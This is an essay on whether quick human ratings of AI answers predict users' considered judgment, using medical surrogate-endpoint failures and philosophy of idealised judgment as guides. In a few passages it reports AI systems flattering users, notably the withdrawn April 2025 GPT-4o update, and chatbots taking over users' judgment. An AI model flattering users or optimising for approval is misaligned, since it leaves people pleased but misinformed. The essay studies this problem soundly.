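# When quick human ratings of AI can stand in for considered judgment

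## Surrogate endpoints and quick ratings of AI

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because the outcome takes too long or costs too much to observe. The term comes from clinical trials, in which a blood test or a scan may stand in for survival. Developers of AI systems make a similar substitution. They want to know whether an answer was useful to the person who asked for it, but they use ratings they can collect in bulk, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, from people who have only just read the answers.

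A quick rating of an AI answer can differ from the user's considered judgment. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight people ran a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a conversation on five-point scales soon after it ended, and again when an email on a similar subject arrived, on average 44 hours later. One participant, a realtor, relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues by email with complete confidence. One of them explained that the policy was no longer in force. She checked another source, found that the colleague was right, and thought less of the answer. The study had no thumbs-up button, but she would almost certainly have pressed one before her colleague corrected her.

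When participants rated the same 71 conversations a second time, they changed 40 of their trust ratings, lowering 32. This result is only suggestive, because trust was the one scale of five where the shift was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.045), and five independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time.

### Terms from clinical trials

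The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) describes an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that reflects an outcome of interest. A proper definition specifies what to assess, when, and with which tools. A surrogate endpoint substitutes for "a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". Researchers use it because they expect it to predict the benefit, even though it does not measure the benefit directly.

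Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, called the outcome that a surrogate stands in for the "true" endpoint. Under his demanding definition, a measure is a surrogate only if comparing treatments on it is a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. For an AI system, the true endpoint is considered judgment, the verdict a person reaches under stated better conditions, such as more time or experience of the consequences. The surrogate is the quick rating, a verdict that someone gives at once and with little effort.

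The Working Group also grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated one has strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit. That validation applies only in a defined context. A thumbs-up rating starts as a candidate surrogate, and evidence that it works for one purpose does not show that it works for another.

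An intervention is whatever the experimenter changes, typically a drug in medicine, though in AI it may be a new prompt, a training run or a different reward signal. A trial compares groups called arms. *Arms, Groups, and Cohorts*, a help page of the US trial registry, defines an arm as a group of participants who receive a specific intervention, or none, under a plan the researchers set before the trial begins. In a randomised experiment, which software companies call an A/B test, chance decides who joins which arm. With enough participants, the arms then differ little except in the intervention, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates its effect.

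*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Meta randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of three models. The models differed only in how much weight their training gave to "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to an answer. Each arm of the experiment covered at least a million prompts. Compared with the model whose training gave hearts no weight, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a moderate weight and 28% higher with a larger one. Because users were assigned at random, there is little doubt that the change in training caused the rise. But hearts are only the surrogate, and finding out whether the new models served people better would require measuring considered judgment in the same arms.

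### From a rating to a trained model

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They usually begin using human ratings after that.

Quick ratings come either from paid annotators, who pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, or from ordinary users, who react to a single answer. In Meta's product, a user presses and holds on a message and picks the heart, which happens for roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers labelled every other message zero, so the data don't distinguish a satisfied user who moved on from an annoyed user who gave up.

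Training requires far more ratings than people can give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the answer, and whether the answer received a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart.

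Comparisons between two answers need a slightly different set-up. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect these chances, so a score can't be interpreted on its own.

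The last step trains the policy, which is the model that writes the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. At Meta, the policy wrote four answers at a time, and the researchers used the best-scoring one for the update, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They repeated this for around 10,000 steps. Reward models, rather than people, scored each new answer.

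Human ratings are one of several signals used to train AI. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec (a written statement of how its models should behave) alongside whether users like the answers. Where a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, no rating is necessary. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that training now often includes synthetic data, which developers generate from written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback still has a central role. Anthropic, for example, aimed the later training of Claude Opus 5 at a written constitution and still engages crowd workers to choose between answers, according to the model's July 2026 system card. Ratings probably matter most for advice, explanation and tone, where there are few other ways to check an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI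 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users.

### Medicine and AI side by side

The medical terms carry over as follows, with some slippage.

| In medicine | In AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Conversation | One user may hold many conversations, so they are not independent cases |
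| Drug | Change to the system | Training can aim the change directly at the rating |
| Biomarker | Quick rating | A rating is an opinion, and tone can sway it |
| Survival | Considered judgment | Considered judgment needs a definition before anyone can measure it |
| Trial | One controlled comparison, such as old system against new | Comparisons are cheap, so a company can build up a long record of them |

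The comparison in the biomarker row is somewhat questionable. By the Working Group's definition, a biomarker such as a cholesterol level does not measure how a person feels, but a thumbs-up does. In this respect, a thumbs-up is closer to what medicine calls a patient-reported outcome. For a joke generator, the rating may be the true endpoint. For an answer about a workplace policy, the user's feeling on first reading is useful mainly for predicting their considered judgment.

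### Three uses of a rating

Comparing two finished systems demands the least of quick ratings. A team collects quick ratings of an old version and a new one, then keeps the version rated higher. The ratings only need to identify the better version, so raters may be careless, provided they are equally careless about both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this point about AI judges, and the same algebra applies to people. If raters recognise good and bad answers correctly 70% of the time for both versions, a true gain of five percentage points shows up as a gain of two. The measured gain is still in the right direction, and a larger sample will make it detectable. If raters are more accurate about one version than the other, the worse version can be rated higher.

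Choosing among many candidates requires more of a quick rating, because picking the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average candidate. Picking the winner is still worthwhile in this case, but it stops being worthwhile when the errors depend on a feature that candidates can have more or less of, such as flattery.

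Evidence on real models is mixed. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, for instance by giving a verdict on a personal matter. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick from larger and larger sets. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgment did not change much as the sets grew. Raw thumbs data from real users looked worse, since conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. Selecting answers by rating is therefore not harmful in itself, but its effect depends a good deal on whose ratings are used.

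Using quick ratings as the target of training is the most demanding use, because the candidate answers are no longer fixed. Each update moves the model toward whatever scored well, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent when people gave their ratings. Even if a team carefully measured the link between quick ratings and considered judgment, it did so on the old answers, and the link may not hold for the new ones.

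Han and colleagues used one reward model for all of these purposes. To test the first, they averaged its scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, then compared the averages with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, and they recommend checking the score before a release, along with separate checks on safety, helpfulness and accuracy. This correlation shows how well predicted hearts forecast actual hearts, but not whether either matches considered judgment. The researchers also hadn't directly optimised any of the ten versions for hearts, so the test doesn't show whether the score would stay accurate for a model trained to raise it.

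### Why agreement on single answers is not enough

The natural way to check quick ratings is to collect considered ratings of the same answers and count how often the two agree. High agreement is reassuring, but it shows less than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose people judge 1,000 answers from an old system and 1,000 from a new one, first immediately and then again after reflection.

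| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Liked at once and on reflection | 700 | 700 |
| Liked at once, disliked on reflection | 50 | 90 |
| Disliked at once, liked on reflection | 50 | 10 |
| Disliked both times | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement between the verdicts | 90% | 90% |
| Quick approval | 75% | 79% |
| Considered approval | 75% | 71% |

Agreement is 90% in both arms. Quick approval rises by four points and considered approval falls by four, so a team that relied on the quick rating would ship the worse system. Both shifts come entirely from the 100 answers in 1,000 on which the verdicts disagree. A team choosing among twenty candidates would be at greater risk, because the top scorer probably owes part of its lead to answers that people like at once and regret later. Training on quick ratings would be riskier still if such answers are the easiest kind to produce more of.

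Quick ratings and considered judgments can also agree for reasons unrelated to any change in the system. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain how this happens in medicine. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival, so the two are correlated across patients even if a treatment's effects on them are unrelated. Easy questions could have the same effect with a chatbot if people like the answers at once and still like them a week later. Part of Meta's case for the heart is open to this objection. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week, after controls for early usage. But people who enjoy chatbots may well send more hearts and come back more often, whichever model they use.

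Schultzberg proposes analyzing changes to the system rather than individual answers. For a decision to ship on the surrogate alone, the relevant evidence is a record of comparable past changes, with the measured effect of each on both the surrogate and the outcome. An agreement study contains no such pairs of measurements, however many answers it covers. If none of the recorded changes involved training on the rating, a team would still have to guess how the first change that did would affect the outcome.

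## How surrogate endpoints have failed and succeeded in medicine

Medicine has a long record of trials that measured both a surrogate and the outcome it stood in for. In some of them, the drug moved the surrogate as doctors had hoped, but more patients died. These failures are worth studying in detail because the case for each surrogate was good enough that a sensible reader of the earlier evidence would probably have backed the drug.

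### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers often produce extra beats, and survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats. Doctors reasoned that this would reduce sudden deaths, and they prescribed the drugs before there was proof that it did. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) estimate that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took such drugs.

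The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose first results appeared in *Preliminary report* (1989), tested this reasoning in people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Patients first tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. Suppression required a cut of 80–90% in extra beats, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The drugs achieved this in 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%), and only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. This design strongly favoured the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

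Over an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 (7.7%) on the drugs and 22 (3.0%) on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo, which works out to one extra death for every 21 people treated.

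Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-lethal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so a study that tracked these milder events but was too small to detect a difference in deaths would have produced reassuring results.

The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. Arrhythmia accounted for 43 of the 63 deaths on treatment, compared with 16 deaths on placebo. But another 17 treated patients died of other heart problems, mostly heart attacks with shock or chronic heart failure, compared with 5 on placebo. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the excess deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle that was still short of blood. If that is right, the drugs had both a helpful and a harmful effect on damaged hearts, and the monitor detected only the helpful one.

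### Raising HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles that include high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and low-density lipoprotein (LDL). People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, while people with more LDL cholesterol have more. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks it should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol. Genetic evidence also suggested that blocking CETP would help. *Obicetrapib*, a review of these drugs, reports that in 1990 researchers linked an inherited lack of CETP to very high HDL cholesterol and less coronary disease. Mice without the protein also developed clogged arteries more slowly.

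Torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large outcome trial. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) randomised 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. All took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL was 72.1% higher than at the start and LDL was 24.9% lower.

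The investigators planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days because patients on torcetrapib were doing worse. The American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), reports that 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the others, and 1.2% died, compared with 0.8%. Barter and colleagues estimated that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58%, with a wide confidence interval of 14% to 119%.

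Torcetrapib also had unintended effects. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt. Higher blood pressure was the most obvious possible cause of the harm, but ACC notes that patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often (0.9%) than the rest (1.5%). That comparison wasn't randomised, so higher blood pressure may still have contributed. The investigators saw signs of an off-target effect, meaning one unrelated to CETP, but could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

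Later trials make the off-target explanation more likely and also suggest that HDL was never a good surrogate for this purpose. Anacetrapib, another CETP blocker, significantly reduced major coronary events among 30,449 patients. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* credits the benefit to a fall in apolipoprotein B, a protein carried by LDL and similar particles, rather than to the rise in HDL. Niacin, an unrelated drug, raises HDL by 14–20%, but *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)* notes that adding it to a statin increased side effects and did not change cardiovascular events.

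The most worrying torcetrapib result concerns LDL, a much better surrogate. The REVEAL paper gives the usual rule that lowering LDL by about 40 mg/dL for four to five years cuts coronary events and strokes by about a fifth. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 22 mg/dL compared with the control group, which by that rule should eventually prevent roughly one event in nine. Events instead rose by a quarter, so even a well-supported surrogate predicted the wrong direction for a drug that had other effects as well.

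### Making bones denser

Osteoporosis thins bones until they break easily. Sodium fluoride stimulates the body to form bone, and Kleerekoper noted in introducing one of the controlled trials that uncontrolled studies had suggested it also reduced fractures. It seems obvious that denser bone would break less often, so testing this might look unnecessary.

The best-known fluoride trial enrolled 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and at least one broken vertebra. For four years, half took 75 mg of fluoride a day, half took a placebo, and all took calcium. Median bone density in the fluoride group rose by 35% in the lower spine, an unusually large change for a surrogate endpoint, and by 12% in the neck of the thigh bone.

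*Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides by DeMets, reports 163 new spinal fractures among women on fluoride and 136 among women on placebo. Outside the spine, the counts were 72 and 24. DeMets marks the spinal difference as statistically significant, but that looks like a mistake. Even if every fracture were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two equal groups about 12% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because one woman can have several fractures. The excess outside the spine is much harder to attribute to chance.

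Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the available trials and similarly found that fluoride made the lower spine denser without reducing spinal fractures, and that higher doses increased fractures elsewhere.

The likely cause is that fluoride increased bone density without a matching increase in strength. In untreated women, dense bone is usually strong because it formed normally. Fluoride added bone of a different quality, and the scan measured its mineral content but not how much load it could bear. The gains were also largest in the spongy bone of the spine, while the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly compact bone, lost about 4% of its density.

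### Delaying tumour growth

Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow new blood vessels. Cancer trials often judge such drugs by progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Growing tumours kill people, so a drug that delays growth ought to delay death. This surrogate also gives results much sooner than overall survival does, and it isn't affected by treatments that patients take after the trial drug.

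The E2100 trial gave 722 patients with advanced breast cancer the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with bevacizumab. Median progression-free survival was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 without it. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use of bevacizumab in 2008 because it delayed progression, under a scheme for promising drugs, and revoked the approval in 2011. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay on surrogates from the US think tank Institute for Progress, attributes the reversal to confirmatory studies that found no effect on survival.

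Why the delay did not lengthen life is less clear than in the other three cases. After their tumours began to grow again, patients lived for roughly 19 months in the paclitaxel arm and about 15 in the bevacizumab arm. These figures are rough because medians don't subtract exactly. The drug may have postponed growth, with the tumours then growing faster until they caught up. Or it may have lengthened life slightly, but more than a year of later treatments and ordinary variation hid the gain, since the trial was too small to distinguish a gain of one or two months from none. Either way, patients had the drug's side effects for a benefit seen mainly on scans.

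Bevacizumab failed less badly than CAST's drugs or torcetrapib. Those drugs improved a surrogate that normally goes with a better true endpoint but made the true endpoint worse, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For someone deciding whether to rely on a surrogate, the more common worry may be the milder failure, in which a seemingly large gain turns out to bring little benefit.

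### Surrogates that have worked

Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate. Institute for Progress cites it as fully validated for preventing stroke, and DeMets and colleagues accept it for trials of drugs that lower blood pressure. The evidence comes from trials that measured both the fall in pressure and what happened to patients. High pressure also damages blood vessels directly, but the argument for suppressing extra heartbeats included a good mechanism too, without completed trials to support it.

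In HIV trials, viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a good surrogate for illness and death because the virus does the damage and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. In 1997 the ACTG 320 trial tested adding indinavir, then a new type of drug, to two older ones. Viral load fell further in patients who took all three drugs, and 6% of them developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took only the older two. Regulators now accept viral load as evidence when approving HIV drugs.

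Earlier trials had often relied on the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. DeMets describes a comparison of two drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, in 467 patients. After two months, didanosine was ahead by 20 cells (p = 0.009). By the end, 100 patients on didanosine had died, compared with 88 on zalcitabine (p = 0.07). The difference in deaths may be noise, but the survival data did not support choosing didanosine based on cell count.

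LDL cholesterol probably has the most varied evidence behind it. In an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, the cardiologist Kausik Ray says that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. He estimates that events fall in proportion to LDL, by about 22% for each 38 mg/dL drop. Each kind of drug has its own side effects, so if five unrelated kinds all reduce events in proportion to the fall in LDL, it is hard to argue that some other property of the drugs is responsible.

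Regulators still approve drugs based on this evidence. Enlicitide, a pill, was approved in July 2026 after two trials in 3,207 adults in which it lowered LDL by 56% and 59%, before any trial had shown that it reduced heart attacks. Outcome trials already support injected antibodies against the same target, so the approval is fairly low-risk. But enlicitide could still have other effects that outweigh the benefit of better cholesterol levels, as torcetrapib did.

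Bone density is perhaps the most surprising success. In December 2025 the FDA qualified it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013 and drew on decades of existing data. Changes in density predict changes in fractures for the treatments in those data, although fluoride raised density without reducing fractures.

Few surrogates have been proven. Institute for Progress cites a 2024 systematic review of 37 surrogates in use for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Of the 15 with at least one, only 3 showed consistently strong associations. The other 34 aren't necessarily bad, because most of them haven't been tested this way in published work.

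### One surrogate, several verdicts

Progression-free survival failed as a surrogate for bevacizumab in breast cancer, but in advanced colorectal cancer it is highly predictive of overall survival, according to the Institute for Progress, which finds it has little validity in breast cancer. The measurement is essentially the same in both diseases. One plausible reason for the difference is how long patients live after progression. If few treatments remain and death follows soon, progression-free survival makes up most of a patient's remaining life, so extending it almost has to extend overall survival. If patients typically live another year and a half after progression, as in the bevacizumab trial, there is much more time for the gain to disappear.

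How well a surrogate endpoint works can depend on the treatment as much as on the disease. Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour, and their benefits can arrive late and last for years. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 randomised trials of these drugs, in which the correlation between the effect on progression-free survival and the effect on overall survival was only 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). The correlation for tumour shrinkage was slightly higher, at 0.57. Both estimates are so uncertain that the surrogates might be nearly useless or fairly good. DeMets and colleagues conclude that what doctors learned about these measures from chemotherapy does not carry over to checkpoint inhibitors.

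A surrogate endpoint that works for one drug may fail for another in the same class. For example, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* compares four CETP blockers and finds that their effects on cholesterol, blood pressure, deaths and cardiovascular events differ substantially, although all four act on the same protein.

*Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* states that a surrogate makes sense only for a specified clinical endpoint, class of intervention and population. For example, we can't determine whether progression-free survival is valid in general, but we can determine whether it predicts overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer under chemotherapy.

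A bad result counts against a surrogate mainly in the setting that produced it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors stretched CAST's result from patients with recent heart attacks to patients with many other heart conditions in which nobody had shown the same harm.

For AI, the corresponding question is whether a particular kind of rating predicts considered judgment for a particular kind of request and a particular kind of change to the system. Thumbs-up ratings might predict considered judgment well when a team changes how its chatbot explains recipes. That would be little evidence that they predict it for medical questions, and not much better evidence that they predict it for recipes after training that made the chatbot friendlier.

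### Four routes to failure

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials: are we being misled?*, a 1996 article by Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, classifies the ways a surrogate can mislead. Their slogan was that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A surrogate is safest when the disease harms the patient only through it and the treatment also works only through it. DeMets reproduces their diagrams of four ways this can fail. Real cases can fit more than one of the four, and torcetrapib fits two.

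First, the surrogate may not be on the path from the disease to the outcome. HDL is the most likely example. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, perhaps because the same habits and genes produce both, but raising HDL with niacin did not prevent heart attacks. Tidy formatting could be a similar surrogate in quick ratings. Careful writers tend to be accurate and to lay out their work well, so raters reasonably learn to like headings and neat lists. If a developer trains a model to add headings to the same content, ratings may go up without the answers becoming more useful.

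Sometimes the surrogate does lie on a real causal path, but the disease has several and the treatment blocks only that one. The newest large failure in cardiology may be an example. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle, and human genetics strongly suggests that it causes heart disease. The American Heart Association's news release *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that, in a trial of more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease, the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% but made no difference to the timing of heart attacks, strokes and other major events. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, told NPR he was shocked. Ray, in the interview with Campbell, still regards Lp(a) as a cause, and suggests that lowering it might help only at higher levels, with longer treatment, or in people whose other risks are uncontrolled. If other causes were driving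 most of the events in these patients, lowering Lp(a) would change little. Bevacizumab may be another example, since survival depended on much that happened after the delay it produced.

An answer about a tenancy dispute has a similar structure. Its value to the tenant depends on both its clarity and its legal correctness. The tenant can tell immediately whether it is clear, but may not find out whether it is correct until after writing to the landlord. A change that makes answers clearer without fixing their errors could raise quick ratings a lot but barely improve considered judgments of them.

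In the third route, the treatment helps but the surrogate doesn't show it. Checkpoint inhibitors, for example, can prolong life through slow effects that an early scan misses. DeMets gives another example from a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes, which compared tight control of blood sugar with ordinary care. Early on, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye, the surrogate for later blindness, were if anything worse under tight control, but longer follow-up showed less loss of vision and less need for laser surgery.

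Developers could easily make this mistake and never find out. Suppose a new version of a chatbot more often tells users that their business plan has a flaw, or asks a question before it answers. Few people enjoy that at the time, so the thumbs-up rate stays flat or dips, and the team drops the change. Some of those users would have been grateful a month later, but the team never learns this because it has already withdrawn the new version.

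In the last route, the one that killed people, the treatment has the intended effect on the surrogate but also affects the patient through an unrelated path. CAST's drugs almost certainly belong here, as does torcetrapib, which affected blood pressure and aldosterone. Fluoride's damage to bone quality is at least closely related. A counterpart in AI would be training that makes a chatbot warmer, which users rate well, but also more likely to agree with mistaken beliefs. Users would then leave the conversation pleased and act on the mistake. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 looks like a case of this, although it combined several changes.

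Knowing the routes helps a team decide where to look but is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. The CAST and torcetrapib investigators had thousands of patients and complete records, yet could not determine which mechanism caused the harm. Because such causal knowledge is always imperfect, DeMets and colleagues also ask for meta-analyses of finished trials that compare a treatment's net effect on the surrogate with its net effect on patients. A developer with a convincing explanation of why thumbs-up ratings track usefulness is in roughly the same position as cardiologists were with extra heartbeats before CAST.

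## Defining the considered judgment to be predicted

A team has to write down what it means by considered judgment before it can test whether a thumbs-up predicts it. Cardiologists could test their reasoning about extra heartbeats because everyone agreed on how to count deaths, but there is no agreed way to measure considered judgment. Suppose one team asks users to reconsider an answer after a night's sleep, and another asks them after a month of living with the consequences. Quick ratings might predict the first judgment well and the second badly without either team having made a mistake, because the teams chose different true endpoints.

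### Considered judgments and ideal advisers

The best-known account of considered judgment comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In his 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he wanted to test moral principles against the judgments of sensible people, so he had to define which people and which judgments counted. His competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own.

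Rawls then set seven conditions on the judgment itself. The judge must not face punishment for the verdict or stand to gain from it. The case must be real and preferably ordinary. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing. The judge must also feel sure of the verdict and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. Competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.

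Rawls refused to define competent judges by what they conclude, because their agreement could not support a principle if he had picked them for accepting it. Similarly, if a company treats a user's second thoughts as "considered" only when its own staff share them, the user's agreement is no evidence that the staff are right.

Rawls gave a shorter definition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises it as requiring that a person have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Someone who has just read an answer about chest pain may lack the ability and the opportunity because they are frightened and poorly informed. For Rawls, considered judgments were only the starting point. People then adjust their judgments and general principles to fit each other, ideally after weighing every relevant argument,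 until they reach what he called reflective equilibrium, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it.

Rawls ruled out judges with a stake in the case because he had disputes between people in mind. That rule makes little sense for personal advice, which is meant to serve the user's own interests. Ideal-adviser theories fit better, because they concern what is good for one person. People often want things out of ignorance, such as a drink from a glass that holds bleach, so these theories appeal to what a person would want if fully informed. Henry Sidgwick considered a version of the idea in 1874.

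A 2012 LessWrong post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 illustrates a flaw in the simple version. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking the informed self to advise the actual one. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his question as "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want". The same correction applies to a questionnaire. A user who learned something from an answer a month ago may now find it obvious and rate it lower, so the team should ask whether it was a good answer to give them at the time.

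The philosopher David Enoch objects that there is no reason to improve the conditions of judgment unless a right answer exists independently of the judgment. People change a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. But if a person's verdict is what makes something good for them, Enoch sees no reason for an informed verdict to count for more than an ignorant one. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing between. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester lets them cleanse their palate and varies the order of the flavours, and can do this without knowing which flavour will win. Developers can use the same standard. Each condition should help the rater see more accurately what the answer was or did, and the team should fix the conditions before it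 knows which version of the system those conditions favour.

### Five measurable versions

*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a more practical standard than the judgment of a fully informed person, whom nobody can interview. A person spends a few days on a question and can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk with others. The proposal also includes an oracle that gives the person's considered answer to any further question, which is harder to arrange. Developers can provide some of these resources without the others. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to lend her brother £5,000 to open a café. The assistant advises her to lend it under a written agreement, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

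The easiest version to collect is the rating she gives after more time. The team shows her the conversation again the next day and asks for a second rating, which takes little more than a notification. This removes some of the effects of haste, mood and a pleasant tone. But if she didn't know that most of her brother's earlier loans went unpaid, she still won't know it a day later. More time also helps only people who can use it. *Implementing our considered judgment* points out that a four-year-old's considered view of political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction.

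The team could instead give her more information, such as a page on how loans within families tend to turn out. This version is closest to the ideal-adviser theories, and it can expose an error that rereading never would. But somebody has to choose the information, and the choice can steer the verdict. Cailloux and Meinard (2018) address this problem in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*. They want to find the view a person would hold after taking all the relevant arguments into account, but an analyst only ever knows some of those arguments, so they suggest looking for the part of a person's reasoning that stays the same as new arguments arrive. The team could show her the best argument against the loan and ask whether it defeats her reason for making it.

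Expert help goes further, because an expert can notice what she would not think to ask, such as whether the written agreement would hold up in court. But it is expensive, and the expert knows less than she does about her brother and how much the money matters to her. She may also defer to the expert completely, and then the team has collected the expert's judgment instead of hers. The team should ask the expert to explain rather than recommend, and record her verdict separately.

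In discussion, other people bring experiences and objections that a fact sheet would leave out. Her brother might also have something to say, and under Rawls's conditions he would be heard. But the team has to bring several people together for each answer, and many users won't want to discuss family money with strangers. Groups also put pressure on their members, so she should give her final rating in private.

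The last version is her judgment after she has acted on the answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that people revised their ratings after running code that a chatbot had written or trying out its ideas. Only this version captures consequences that nobody foresaw. Collecting it is slow, many users will have stopped replying by then, and some will never have acted at all. Luck can also distort her judgment, since a flood that closes the café will make reasonable advice look bad. Sobel traces full-information theories to John Stuart Mill's test, in which the best judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both. She can't meet that test, because once she has made the loan, she never finds out what refusing it would have been like.

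These are five different true endpoints, and evidence that a quick rating predicts one of them is little evidence that it predicts the other four. If a team suspects that tone sways its raters, a day's delay may be enough. But if errors in advice surface only when someone relies on it, raters would mostly repeat their original mistake after a day's delay.

### Whose judgment the ratings represent

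The café example assumes that the user is the right judge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers who train models on human feedback rarely say what role the raters play, and distinguishes three possible roles.

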